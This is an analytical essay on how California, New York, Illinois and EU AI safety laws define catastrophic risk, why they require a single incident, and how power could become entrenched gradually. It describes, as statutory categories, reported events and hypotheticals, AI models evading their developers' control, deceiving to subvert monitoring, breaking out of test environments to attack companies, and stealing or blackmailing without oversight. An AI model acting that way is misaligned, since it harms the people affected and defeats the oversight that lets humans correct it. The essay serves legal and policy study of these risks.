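# Single catastrophes and gradual entrenchment of power in AI risk law

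## How do AI safety laws define a catastrophe?

AI safety laws require companies that build the most capable AI systems to assess, disclose and report the dangers of those systems. In the United States, the states have acted first. California enacted its law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. All three laws apply to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the central term in all three is "catastrophic risk".

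Catastrophe has a narrower meaning in AI safety laws than in ordinary speech. It covers the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of a few listed things. Harm can also occur without such an incident, as when power becomes entrenched, meaning that someone's hold on it sustains itself and others can hardly contest or reverse it. This could happen if a government handed its decisions to AI systems one department at a time, or if an economy came to depend on one provider. How much of this a safety law can cover depends first on its definition of harm, because nearly every duty in the law relies on that definition.

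### The California text, element by element

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). According to the official heading of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the governor approved it on 29 September 2025. It took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text. The law defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence, with each part narrowing the one before, and then lists three exclusions.

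The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer's duties apply before anyone is harmed. The legislature did not define "foreseeable" or "material" or attach a probability to either. It also did not specify whose foresight counts, although in practice the developer makes the first judgement because it carries out the assessments.

The risk must be that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm. The developer's conduct need not be the sole or main cause. If a terrorist releases a pathogen that a model helped to design, the terrorist is the principal cause, but the developer may still have contributed materially. Because this wording concerns the developer's conduct, a bank, ministry or police force's reliance on the model is relevant only through the developer's decision to deploy it.

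The casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the figure as more than 100 deaths, so the legislature lowered this threshold before passing the bill. The alternative threshold is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Property includes intangible property, which would cover data or trade secrets, but a separate section excludes any loss in the value of equity, so a stock market crash does not count however large it is. There are no other thresholds, so a court losing its independence, or a city becoming unable to run its services without one supplier, does not count unless people are also hurt or property is also lost.

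The harm must arise from "a single incident". The phrase directly follows the property figure, so a lawyer could argue that it limits only the billion dollars in damage and not the casualties. The better reading applies it to both, because the list of things the model must have done is attached to the same phrase. If the phrase did not limit casualties, neither would the list, and the law would cover any 51 deaths to which a developer's model materially contributed, whatever the model had done. The legislature did not define "incident", so the text sets no limit on how long one may last.

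In that incident the frontier model must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

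The second item excludes a cyberattack that a person closely directs using the model as a tool, because the attack has meaningful human supervision. The third item concerns a model that escapes control. It does not obviously describe an institution whose staff chose to gradually hand control to a model that did what they asked.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form, harm from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute, and "lawful activity of the federal government". The last exclusion matters most for questions of power, because a national government is one of the likelier places for power to concentrate. Under the closing provisions, California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer.

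Under the statute, a model that helped someone build a nerve agent would meet the definition only if that help created a material risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar loss. Short accounts of the law tend to leave out this requirement. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), for instance, lists a death toll of at least 50, the involvement of chemical or biological weapons, and theft or damage above $1 billion as alternative ways to meet the definition.

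### What hangs on the definition

A statutory definition takes effect only through the provisions that use it, and nearly all of SB 53's provisions use its definition of catastrophic risk.

The main duty falls on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which the law defines as the company's protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. In it, the company sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and explains how it uses outside assessors and secures unreleased models. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortly before the bill passed, calls this a "very light-touch approach" because the law sets no safety standard and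 only requires developers to explain what they do. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments for that model.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Its framework must address the possibility that a model circumvents oversight. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the public does not see them.

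Incident reports work differently, since they look back at something that has happened. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of occurrence qualify:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
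2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. developers or users lose control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
4. a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth category requires no actual harm, but it still requires a "catastrophic risk". According to the committee analysis, late amendments narrowed several of the categories to occurrences that result in harm, one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies. CalMatters reported that advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold because the present one misses such incidents. If an agent hacks a company without injuring anyone or causing damage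 on the billion-dollar scale, the incident falls under none of the first three categories and is reportable only if the agent's conduct meets every part of the fourth.

The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the definition determines which statements are covered. It also affects which disclosures by employees are protected. The whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition because it covers any foundation model (a general-purpose model of any size), while the main chapter covers only frontier models. Both definitions have the same figures, single-incident requirement and list of conduct.

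A developer's staff might conclude that a state benefits agency could no longer decide cases without the company's model. SB 53 would not require the company to assess that dependence, describe it in its framework or report it, unless it also created a foreseeable risk of one of the listed incidents. An employee who disclosed the dependence could not claim protection on the ground that it was a danger covered by the whistleblower chapter.

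*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench bad policy if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait. The law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. If so, its definition of catastrophe affects which evidence is collected as well as which duties companies have. Companies will document weapons, autonomous attacks and loss of control, but the state will get no comparable information on dependence or the transfer of decisions. A later legislature that wanted to address those risks would have much less evidence to work with.

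### New York and Illinois

In 2026, New York's legislature repealed and replaced the version of the RAISE Act it had passed the year before. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word, with the same figures, listed conduct and exclusions, and the equity rule appears as a separate section. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed as Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, repeats the definition. The equity rule appears in Section 25 of an engrossed version of the Illinois act, from before final passage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three regimes "substantially harmonized" and describes them as a de facto national standard, because developers of frontier models operate in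 all three states.

The differences lie mostly in enforcement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
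| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois audit is the largest addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says it has no analog in the other two laws, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026), another law firm's publication, calls it a first for a US state AI law. The auditor tests whether a company complies with the framework and disclosure requirements, including whether its internal controls work. Since those requirements concern catastrophic risk, the audit strengthens their enforcement without widening the definition of a catastrophe.

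Some smaller differences bear more directly on power. Both New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The filings will record who owns each developer, but not which agencies or industries depend on it. Both states also define a "person" by a list that ends with other nongovernmental organizations, so a government that trained its own frontier model would probably not count as a frontier developer.

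The laws also differ in how much they let cities regulate. California bars new local rules on frontier developers only where the rules concern the management of catastrophic risk. Because the state defines catastrophic risk narrowly, a city ordinance about dependence on one AI supplier would arguably survive. The engrossed Illinois bill makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive function of the state. If the enacted act kept that clause, Illinois cities would not have the same freedom, even over harms that the state law does not address.

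### Who reviews the definition

Legislators knew the technology would change, and each of the three laws provides for regular reports to the legislature. The reports cover different subjects.

California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on possible changes to three definitions, those of a "frontier model", a "frontier developer" and a "large frontier developer". These terms determine who is subject to the law. The required review does not include the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The factors the department must weigh also concern who is covered, such as whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The committee analysis shows that an earlier draft would have let the attorney general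 change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. That power would not have extended to the definition of harm either.

The Office of Emergency Services must also report every year, starting on 1 January 2027, but its report consists of anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. There is no reason for the report to include an occurrence that never met the definition. The legislature can amend any part of the law by an ordinary bill, but it has not told any agency to examine whether the law describes the right harm.

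New York and Illinois wrote wider clauses than California's. From 1 January 2028, the New York office must publish a yearly report covering developments relevant to the article's purposes and "recommended updates to this article, if any". The Illinois agency has a nearly identical duty, with its first report due by 1 January 2029. Either body could propose a new definition of catastrophic risk. But the duty is weaker than California's, because "if any" permits a report with no recommendations, while California's department must address each of its three definitions. New York's office may also adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency in line with the article's purpose. It therefore has some scope to ask developers for information the statute does not list. However, the bill's opening legislative findings refer to catastrophic risks and threats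 to the public from advanced capabilities, so a rule about slow institutional dependence would have weak legal support.

### The European Union's two definitions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. As in California, the definition requires an identifiable event. It sets no minimum number of casualties or dollar amount of damage, so one death is enough, and a breach of fundamental rights counts even if nobody is physically hurt.

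Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" without requiring that any harm has occurred. It is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or can reasonably be expected to harm, fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate it, and must separately track and report serious incidents. A gradual loss of democratic control could in principle count as a negative effect on society as a whole, but it could not meet either of SB 53's two thresholds of harm.

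The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is limited because it is tied to a model's high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, some of which concern the model's reach. Still, an older and weaker model that an entire civil service had come to rely on might pose no systemic risk under the Act, because the danger would come from the reliance rather than from any unusual capability.

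## Why do these laws require a single incident, and how far can the words stretch?

California's legislators knew about slower harms when they settled on a single incident. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sorted the risks of frontier models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It listed market concentration and single points of failure among the systemic risks and quoted AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's warning that people who control powerful systems may use them to suppress dissent. The definition of catastrophic risk included none of these. The committee did not explain the omission, but there is a strong case for an event threshold, a legal condition that only an identifiable occurrence with a stated amount of damage can meet.

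### The case for an event threshold

A company that faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation needs to know beforehand what the law requires. The California definition gives a developer a fairly clear list of things to test, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack unsupervised. A duty to assess "concentration of power" would give much less guidance, since the developer would have to decide which market or institution to look at and how much influence was too much. Business groups found even the enacted wording too vague in places, and they would have had a better case against a definition with no numbers. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called the whistleblower chapter's terms "inherently subjective" and asked for a "brightline threshold".

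When California's Department of Technology reviews who is subject to SB 53, it must use criteria that favour early determination, simplicity and verification by outsiders. These criteria are also a reasonable test for a definition of harm. An event threshold does well on verification, because a regulator can check deaths and large property losses against death certificates, hospital records and insurance claims without the company's help. It is also simple, at least in its numbers. It does less well on early determination, because a developer cannot know before training whether a model will create a "foreseeable and material" risk.

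Causation is also easier to prove for a single event than for a gradual change. If a model helps someone release a toxin, investigators can work backwards from the victims to the toxin, its maker and the maker's conversations with the model. If a civil service loses its independence over ten years, the causes will include budget cuts, retirements and political pressure, and nobody could say with confidence how much the model contributed. Still, a threshold makes only the size of the harm easy to establish. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that the victim of a piece of malware may never learn that the attacker used AI to write it. SB 53 covers harm only if the developer materially contributed to it, so the state could know the exact losses and still be unable to prove that the law applied.

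Schwarcz and Wolff favour laws like SB 53, which rely on reporting, over laws that make developers liable for damage, because reports build up data about risks that nobody can yet measure. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance. Early policies mostly covered breaches of personal data, because state laws required companies to report those breaches, which gave insurers some figures to work with. Companies mostly kept quiet about ransomware, and when ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. This history supports reporting events that regulators can count and compare. It also shows the drawback of a narrow reporting duty, since companies had not had to report the kind of losses that surprised insurers.

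An event threshold is also easy to comply with. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the legislature that the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did. A developer can test a model's knowledge of weapons in its own laboratory before release, but it could not find out there whether a country's ministries would come to rely on the model, because that depends on what customers, competitors and governments do afterwards.

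In explaining the listed conduct, the committee followed the advice of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. The group recommended that legislators focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. According to the committee, each kind of listed conduct once required expert knowledge that a frontier model can now supply. Dependence on a dominant supplier is much older than AI, and competition law and public procurement rules already deal with parts of it. A legislator could therefore reasonably have left it to those rules, provided that AI does not make such dependence much deeper or harder to reverse.

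Finally, legislators could agree on an event threshold. Newsom had vetoed California's earlier bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. That bill would have created a state board, required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 dropped most of this, and the legislature later cut its highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0.

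New York then moved towards California's wording. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the legislature's RAISE Act with a text that copied SB 53 almost word for word. After an apparent stalemate, legislators accepted the California text as a base and won back some stronger terms, including a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office. They gave up a ban on releasing unsafe models and a plan to define the covered companies by computing cost instead of revenue. None of the disputed points Route Fifty lists concerns the definition of harm. The California committee had already noted that the two bills defined the risks in similar ways, so the bills already agreed on the event threshold before the bargaining began.

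Agreement of this kind shows that a definition can pass, but it is little evidence that the definition covers the right harms. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that conventional risk analysis leads policymakers to dismiss dangers that are hard to quantify, and that AI companies have little reason to prevent diffuse harms because they do not pay for them. He also argues that the largest societal risks come from interactions between complex social and technical systems, not from a single piece of technology. If he is right, some of the most serious harms lack the features that make an event easy to legislate for, such as one model and one chain of causes. But his argument only partly supports a wider definition, because his main concern is "black swans", rare and extreme events like the 2008 financial crisis, and a gradual transfer of power may never produce one.

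### How insurance law counts occurrences

Requiring "a single incident" would matter less if a slow process could count as one. SB 53 does not define "incident", but US courts have been interpreting similar words in other fields for decades.

Suppose a frontier model manages the accounts of 400 companies without human supervision. Because of one flaw in its training, it occasionally bills customers for work that nobody did, and the customers pay. Over three years it sends 20 false invoices for each company, or 8,000 in total. They average $150,000, so the total loss is $1.2 billion. Suppose also that a person who did the same would be guilty of theft by false pretense, one of the listed crimes. The example then meets the property figure and the conduct requirement, and the remaining question is whether the invoices amount to one incident or many.

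Insurers have to decide what counts as one incident because many policies pay up to a limit "per occurrence". The most famous test came after 11 September 2001, when two hijacked aircraft struck the World Trade Center sixteen minutes apart. Silverstein Properties, which had just leased the buildings for 99 years, had bought about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence from some two dozen insurers. The insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two.

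In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003, reproduced by OpenJurist), a federal appeals court found that three of the insurers had agreed to a form that Silverstein's broker had circulated. The form defined an occurrence as all losses "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes", over any length of time and any area. The court held that the attacks could only be one occurrence under that definition. Another insurer, Travelers, had used a form that did not define the term. The court found no settled meaning of "occurrence" in New York law and left a jury to decide how many occurrences there had been. The jury could consider what the parties had intended when they negotiated.

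The World Trade Center attacks therefore counted as one event for some insurers and two for others. In December 2004 a jury decided that they were two occurrences under one group of policies, a finding worth up to $1.1 billion more to Silverstein, according to Pasich (2004), in *World Trade Center Attack Held to Constitute Two Occurrences*. Claims Journal (2006) reports that the appeals court upheld that verdict for nine insurers, and also upheld an earlier verdict that, for other insurers, the attacks were one event. Silverstein became entitled to about $4.6 billion.

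Where an insurance policy doesn't make clear how to count occurrences, courts have used three methods. *The Law of Describing Accidents* (Murray 2009) illustrates them with an importer of animal medicines that keeps its warehouse dark to save electricity and sends the wrong drug to each of twelve dealers. Each dealer sells its drug to ten farmers, whose animals die. A court that looks for the underlying cause would count one occurrence, the practice of keeping the lights off. A court that looks for the acts that made the importer liable would count the twelve wrong shipments. A court that counts effects would find 120 occurrences, one for each farmer.

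For the false invoices, counting by cause gives one incident, because a single flaw in training produced every loss, and the $1.2 billion total is above the threshold. Counting by the acts that create liability might give 400 incidents, one per company the developer supplied, with losses of $3 million each. Counting by effect gives 8,000 incidents of $150,000 each. The losses meet the definition of catastrophic risk only when counted by cause.

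Most courts use some version of that method, which helps the argument for a slow incident. In *Appalachian Insurance Co. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Co.*, an appeals court treated an employer's discriminatory policies as one occurrence even though they had injured many women to different degrees and over time. But Murray mainly objects that the causal method produces inconsistent results. In another case, a court counted eight occurrences when an importer made eight sales of contaminated birdseed to dealers, although the seed had been contaminated only once. A lawyer for the developer could likewise describe the false invoices as separate occurrences.

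The closest match to the wording of SB 53 comes from *Newmont Mines v. Hanover Insurance*, a case that the World Trade Center judges discussed at length. Heavy snow had brought down two parts of a roof several days apart. The trial judge asked the jury whether the losses came from "a single, continuous event or incident" or from separate incidents that were not causally related. The jury found two incidents, and the appeals court upheld both the verdict and the instruction. The argument for a common cause is stronger for the false invoices than for the roof, since each invoice came from the same flaw in the same model. But if a jury could find two incidents in collapses only days apart, another could easily find more than one in three years of invoices.

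The parties' interests also vary in insurance cases but not under SB 53. Murray explains that neither policyholders nor insurers always prefer a higher count of incidents, because the result depends on the limit and the deductible. Under SB 53, anyone who wants the law to apply will argue for one incident, and the developer will argue for many.

### Separate acts and accumulated wrongs in employment law

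Employment law has dealt with the same difficulty in setting deadlines for complaints. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a worker must file a discrimination charge within 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, after the unlawful practice "occurred". In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), a Black employee of the railway company Amtrak complained of incidents going back several years, many of them outside the deadline. The Supreme Court had to decide when each had occurred.

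The Court divided employment claims into two kinds. A dismissal, a refusal to promote or a denied transfer is a discrete act that starts its own deadline, and a worker cannot revive an expired claim over one such act by linking it to a later one. A hostile work environment builds up through repeated conduct, and a single insult may not be unlawful on its own. The Court held that the whole series is one unlawful practice, so if any contributing act falls within the deadline, a court may consider the entire period. All nine justices agreed about discrete acts, but only five supported the rule on hostile environments.

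Each false invoice resembles a dismissal, because it is a complete wrong on its own date and the customer could sue over it separately. Under *Morgan*, the invoices therefore look like 8,000 incidents. The hostile environment rule suits cases in which no single step is unlawful and the harm comes from accumulation, which better describes an institution gradually losing its independence than a series of thefts. The rule shows that judges can treat years of small acts as one legal wrong without making the law unworkable.

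*Morgan*'s accumulation rule would not transfer easily to SB 53, though. The Court was interpreting the word "practice", which ordinarily covers repeated conduct, while California's legislature wrote "single incident". *Morgan* also concerned whether a complaint was on time, not whether separate losses add up to a fixed sum. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Court declined to extend the rule to unequal pay, deciding that the deadline ran from the original pay decision even though the worker lost money with every paycheck afterwards. Congress reversed that outcome in 2009 by providing that each discriminatory paycheck starts a new deadline. If courts read "incident" narrowly, state legislatures could respond the same way.

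### The dispute over "sudden and accidental" pollution

The longest dispute over slow harm concerned pollution. The standard US liability policy for businesses defines an occurrence as an accident, including "continuous or repeated exposure to substantially the same general harmful conditions". That wording was meant to cover injuries that take years to appear. In the early 1970s, insurers excluded pollution unless the discharge was "sudden and accidental". In 1980, Congress made companies pay to clean up old waste sites, and billions of dollars then depended on the meaning of "sudden".

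Insurers argued that "sudden" in the pollution clauses of liability policies meant abrupt, so a tank that had leaked for ten years was not covered. Policyholders argued that it meant unexpected, so a slow leak was covered if nobody had known about it. Courts disagreed, even among the three states that now have frontier AI laws. The Illinois Supreme Court found the word ambiguous in *Outboard Marine v. Liberty Mutual* (1992) and adopted the policyholder's meaning. A California appeals court in *ACL Technologies v. Northbrook* (1993) and New York's highest court in *Northville Industries v. National Union* (1997) both required an abrupt discharge.

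Three years of false invoices could be one incident if the word meant only something that nobody had expected, but not if it carried the same sense of abruptness. SB 53 does not contain the word "sudden", though the legislature could have used it, and this supports the broader reading. But the Illinois decision relied on a rule that courts read unclear policies against the insurers that wrote them. No such rule favours the state when it seeks a penalty under its own statute, and a developer would argue that any doubt should be resolved in its favour. Insurers ended the argument over "sudden" in the mid-1980s by replacing the clause with a broader exclusion that had no exception for sudden discharges.

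### Other clues in SB 53

A court would probably look at the rest of SB 53 before it turned to insurance or employment law, and the evidence there conflicts. Section 5 requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours a broad reading. However, the legislature described those purposes in its opening findings, where the examples of catastrophic risk are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A liberal reading could stretch "incident" to cover a cyberattack that lasted for months, but it would be harder to justify for dispersed losses that had little to do with the dangers the legislature named.

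The reporting rules favour a narrow reading. According to the text in AGORA, every incident report must include "the date of the critical safety incident". The false invoices have 8,000 dates. If they counted as one incident, the developer would have to choose between the first invoice, the day the total passed $1 billion and the day someone noticed the pattern. This makes a broader reading awkward but doesn't rule it out, since the developer could report a starting date and amend it later.

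The legislative history also counts against the broad reading. Senate Bill 1047 had covered damage from a cyberattack or a "series of cyberattacks", so the legislature knew how to include a series. The committee's description of SB 53 listed the casualty and property thresholds and then stated that "such harm must arise from a single incident", which suggests the committee meant the phrase to limit both.

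A court would probably accept that a coordinated attack spread over days or weeks is a single incident, even if it had thousands of victims. It would probably not accept that three years of scattered invoices are one, although the common flaw gives the state a respectable argument. No court in any of the three states appears to have ruled on the phrase, and the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 2027.

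Courts may take some time to rule on what "single incident" means. Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, and a developer that treats slow losses as outside the law will not report them, so the attorney general may never learn of them. A whistleblower could bring the question to court sooner, because an employee responsible for critical safety risks can sue over retaliation if they had "reasonable cause to believe" that they were disclosing a danger from a catastrophic risk. But a court could find that belief reasonable without deciding whether it was correct, which would leave the meaning of "single incident" open.

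### Why a loss of political power would still fall outside the law

Even the broadest reading of "single incident" would not cover a gradual loss of political power, because the other parts of the definition would still exclude it. Suppose that over the same three years a state's agencies came to rely on one company's model to draft their regulations, until their staff could no longer do the work without it. If a court treated the whole process as one incident, it would still have to find that the process met the casualty or property threshold. Influence over public decisions is not property in any ordinary legal sense. The Supreme Court held in *Taylor v. Beckham* (1900) that even an elected official has no property right in the office.

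If the supplier eventually used the state's dependence to raise its prices by $1 billion, the state could argue that it had lost property, since money is property. The state would also have to identify conduct on the statutory list. The company's managers, not an unsupervised model, would have decided to raise the price, and charging a high price to a customer with no alternative is not ordinarily theft or extortion. The model would not have evaded anyone's control either, since it would have drafted what the agencies asked for.

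The list does cover some abuses of power. If a model with no human supervision blackmailed officials, that would be extortion, and if it killed 60 people during a coup, that would be murder. The coup would meet the definition because of the deaths, whether or not it succeeded. The blackmail would count only if it also created a material risk of mass casualties or of a billion-dollar loss. Bribery, election fraud and unlawful surveillance are not on the list, so a model could commit any of them without supervision and still fall outside the second category of conduct. To cover the entrenchment of power, a legislature would therefore have to delete the word "single" and also adopt a different measure of harm and a different list of conduct.

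## How can power become entrenched without any single catastrophe?

The state agencies in the last example lost the ability to draft their own regulations even though nobody had attacked the state and the model had done what its users asked. Several writers on AI risk argue that something similar could happen to a whole society, and that people might be unable to undo it. In one account the slow changes make a sudden collapse possible, while in others no collapse ever comes.

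### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is one abrupt event. The usual example is a superintelligent system, one that surpasses human abilities, which pursues a goal of its own by seizing resources people need. An accumulative catastrophe begins with smaller disruptions that few people would call existential. Over time they weaken the economy, political institutions and public trust, until a fairly modest shock causes a collapse.

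Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance begins in one place, spreads to others, and sometimes grows as its effects feed back on its causes. Past some threshold, even a small disturbance can change how the whole system behaves. For instance, a government might use AI to watch its citizens more closely, the citizens might resist, and the government might respond with still more surveillance; each round would weaken democratic institutions further.

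Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI systems run much of daily life and several problems have grown side by side for years. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices to steal identities and use networks of these devices to attack infrastructure. Small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Democratic governments have adopted mass surveillance, so people censor themselves. In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth.

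The collapse then follows in steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once and leaves billions of people in the dark.
2. Financial markets, which AI systems had already made unstable, crash.
3. Protests and riots spread, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. AI systems in healthcare and communication networks start to fail under the strain.
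5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with an event. If a frontier model carried out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, SB 53 would almost certainly cover it, because blackouts on that scale would kill far more than 50 people. The developer would have to assess the risk of such an attack beforehand, but not the disinformation, unemployment and distrust that turned a blackout into a collapse. The scenario therefore shows that an event threshold accounts for the shock but not for how fragile the society already was. It doesn't show that anyone could gain a permanent hold on power, since hardly anyone is in control by the end.

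Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

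Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and that it calls for better monitoring of critical thresholds and early warning signs. But she does not try to set the thresholds, and she says researchers still have to build and validate models of how the effects interact. Legislators therefore could not yet base a legal trigger on her theory.

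### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a more direct case for entrenchment without a single catastrophe. They argue that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want both because people influence them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot function without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

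A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the customer earns money by doing something useful for someone else. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US economic output, and the share of output that pays for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, households would earn much less in wages and have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. Strikes would also achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

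Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to replace human workers and decision-makers with AI even if nobody wants the overall result. A company that insists on human approval for its decisions may lose business to faster rivals. Companies can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for people but have few equivalent costs for AI. Once workers expect machines to take over a skill, fewer learn it, which leaves fewer people who could do the work instead.

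Similarly, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent citizens whose work no longer paid for it. Dean Ball applies the same reasoning to force in *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay written for an OpenAI blog but expressing only his own views. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. If machines could do those jobs, a ruler might no longer have to bargain with the population. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even regimes that committed atrocities relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic needs, but automation could remove that limit too.

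People might try to use one institution to repair another, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs. But companies that profit from automation would have the money and the motive to influence both legislators and public opinion, and friendlier laws would then make them richer. AI could also give governments much more influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organize. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect that if people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, they will lose influence over the other two faster.

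People could lose influence without becoming poor. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, perhaps through government payments, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Economic growth could then hide the loss of influence. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues propose some metrics and remedies but stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

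The argument relies on AI replacing human work in general. The steady labour share could support either side, since it shows how much the economy still depends on workers but also that a century of automation did not reduce that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do more complex work, while AI may compete with people at almost every cognitive task. This is a forecast about what AI will eventually be able to do, and the history of earlier machines cannot confirm or refute it.

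People also would not necessarily lose their political influence along with their economic value. For decades Norway has drawn a large part of its public revenue from oil, and its citizens still choose their government. However, Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs people to staff its ministries and police. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive for some time after a government comes to rely less on taxing its citizens' work, but it doesn't show what would happen if the government no longer needed their cooperation either.

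### When concentrated power becomes entrenched

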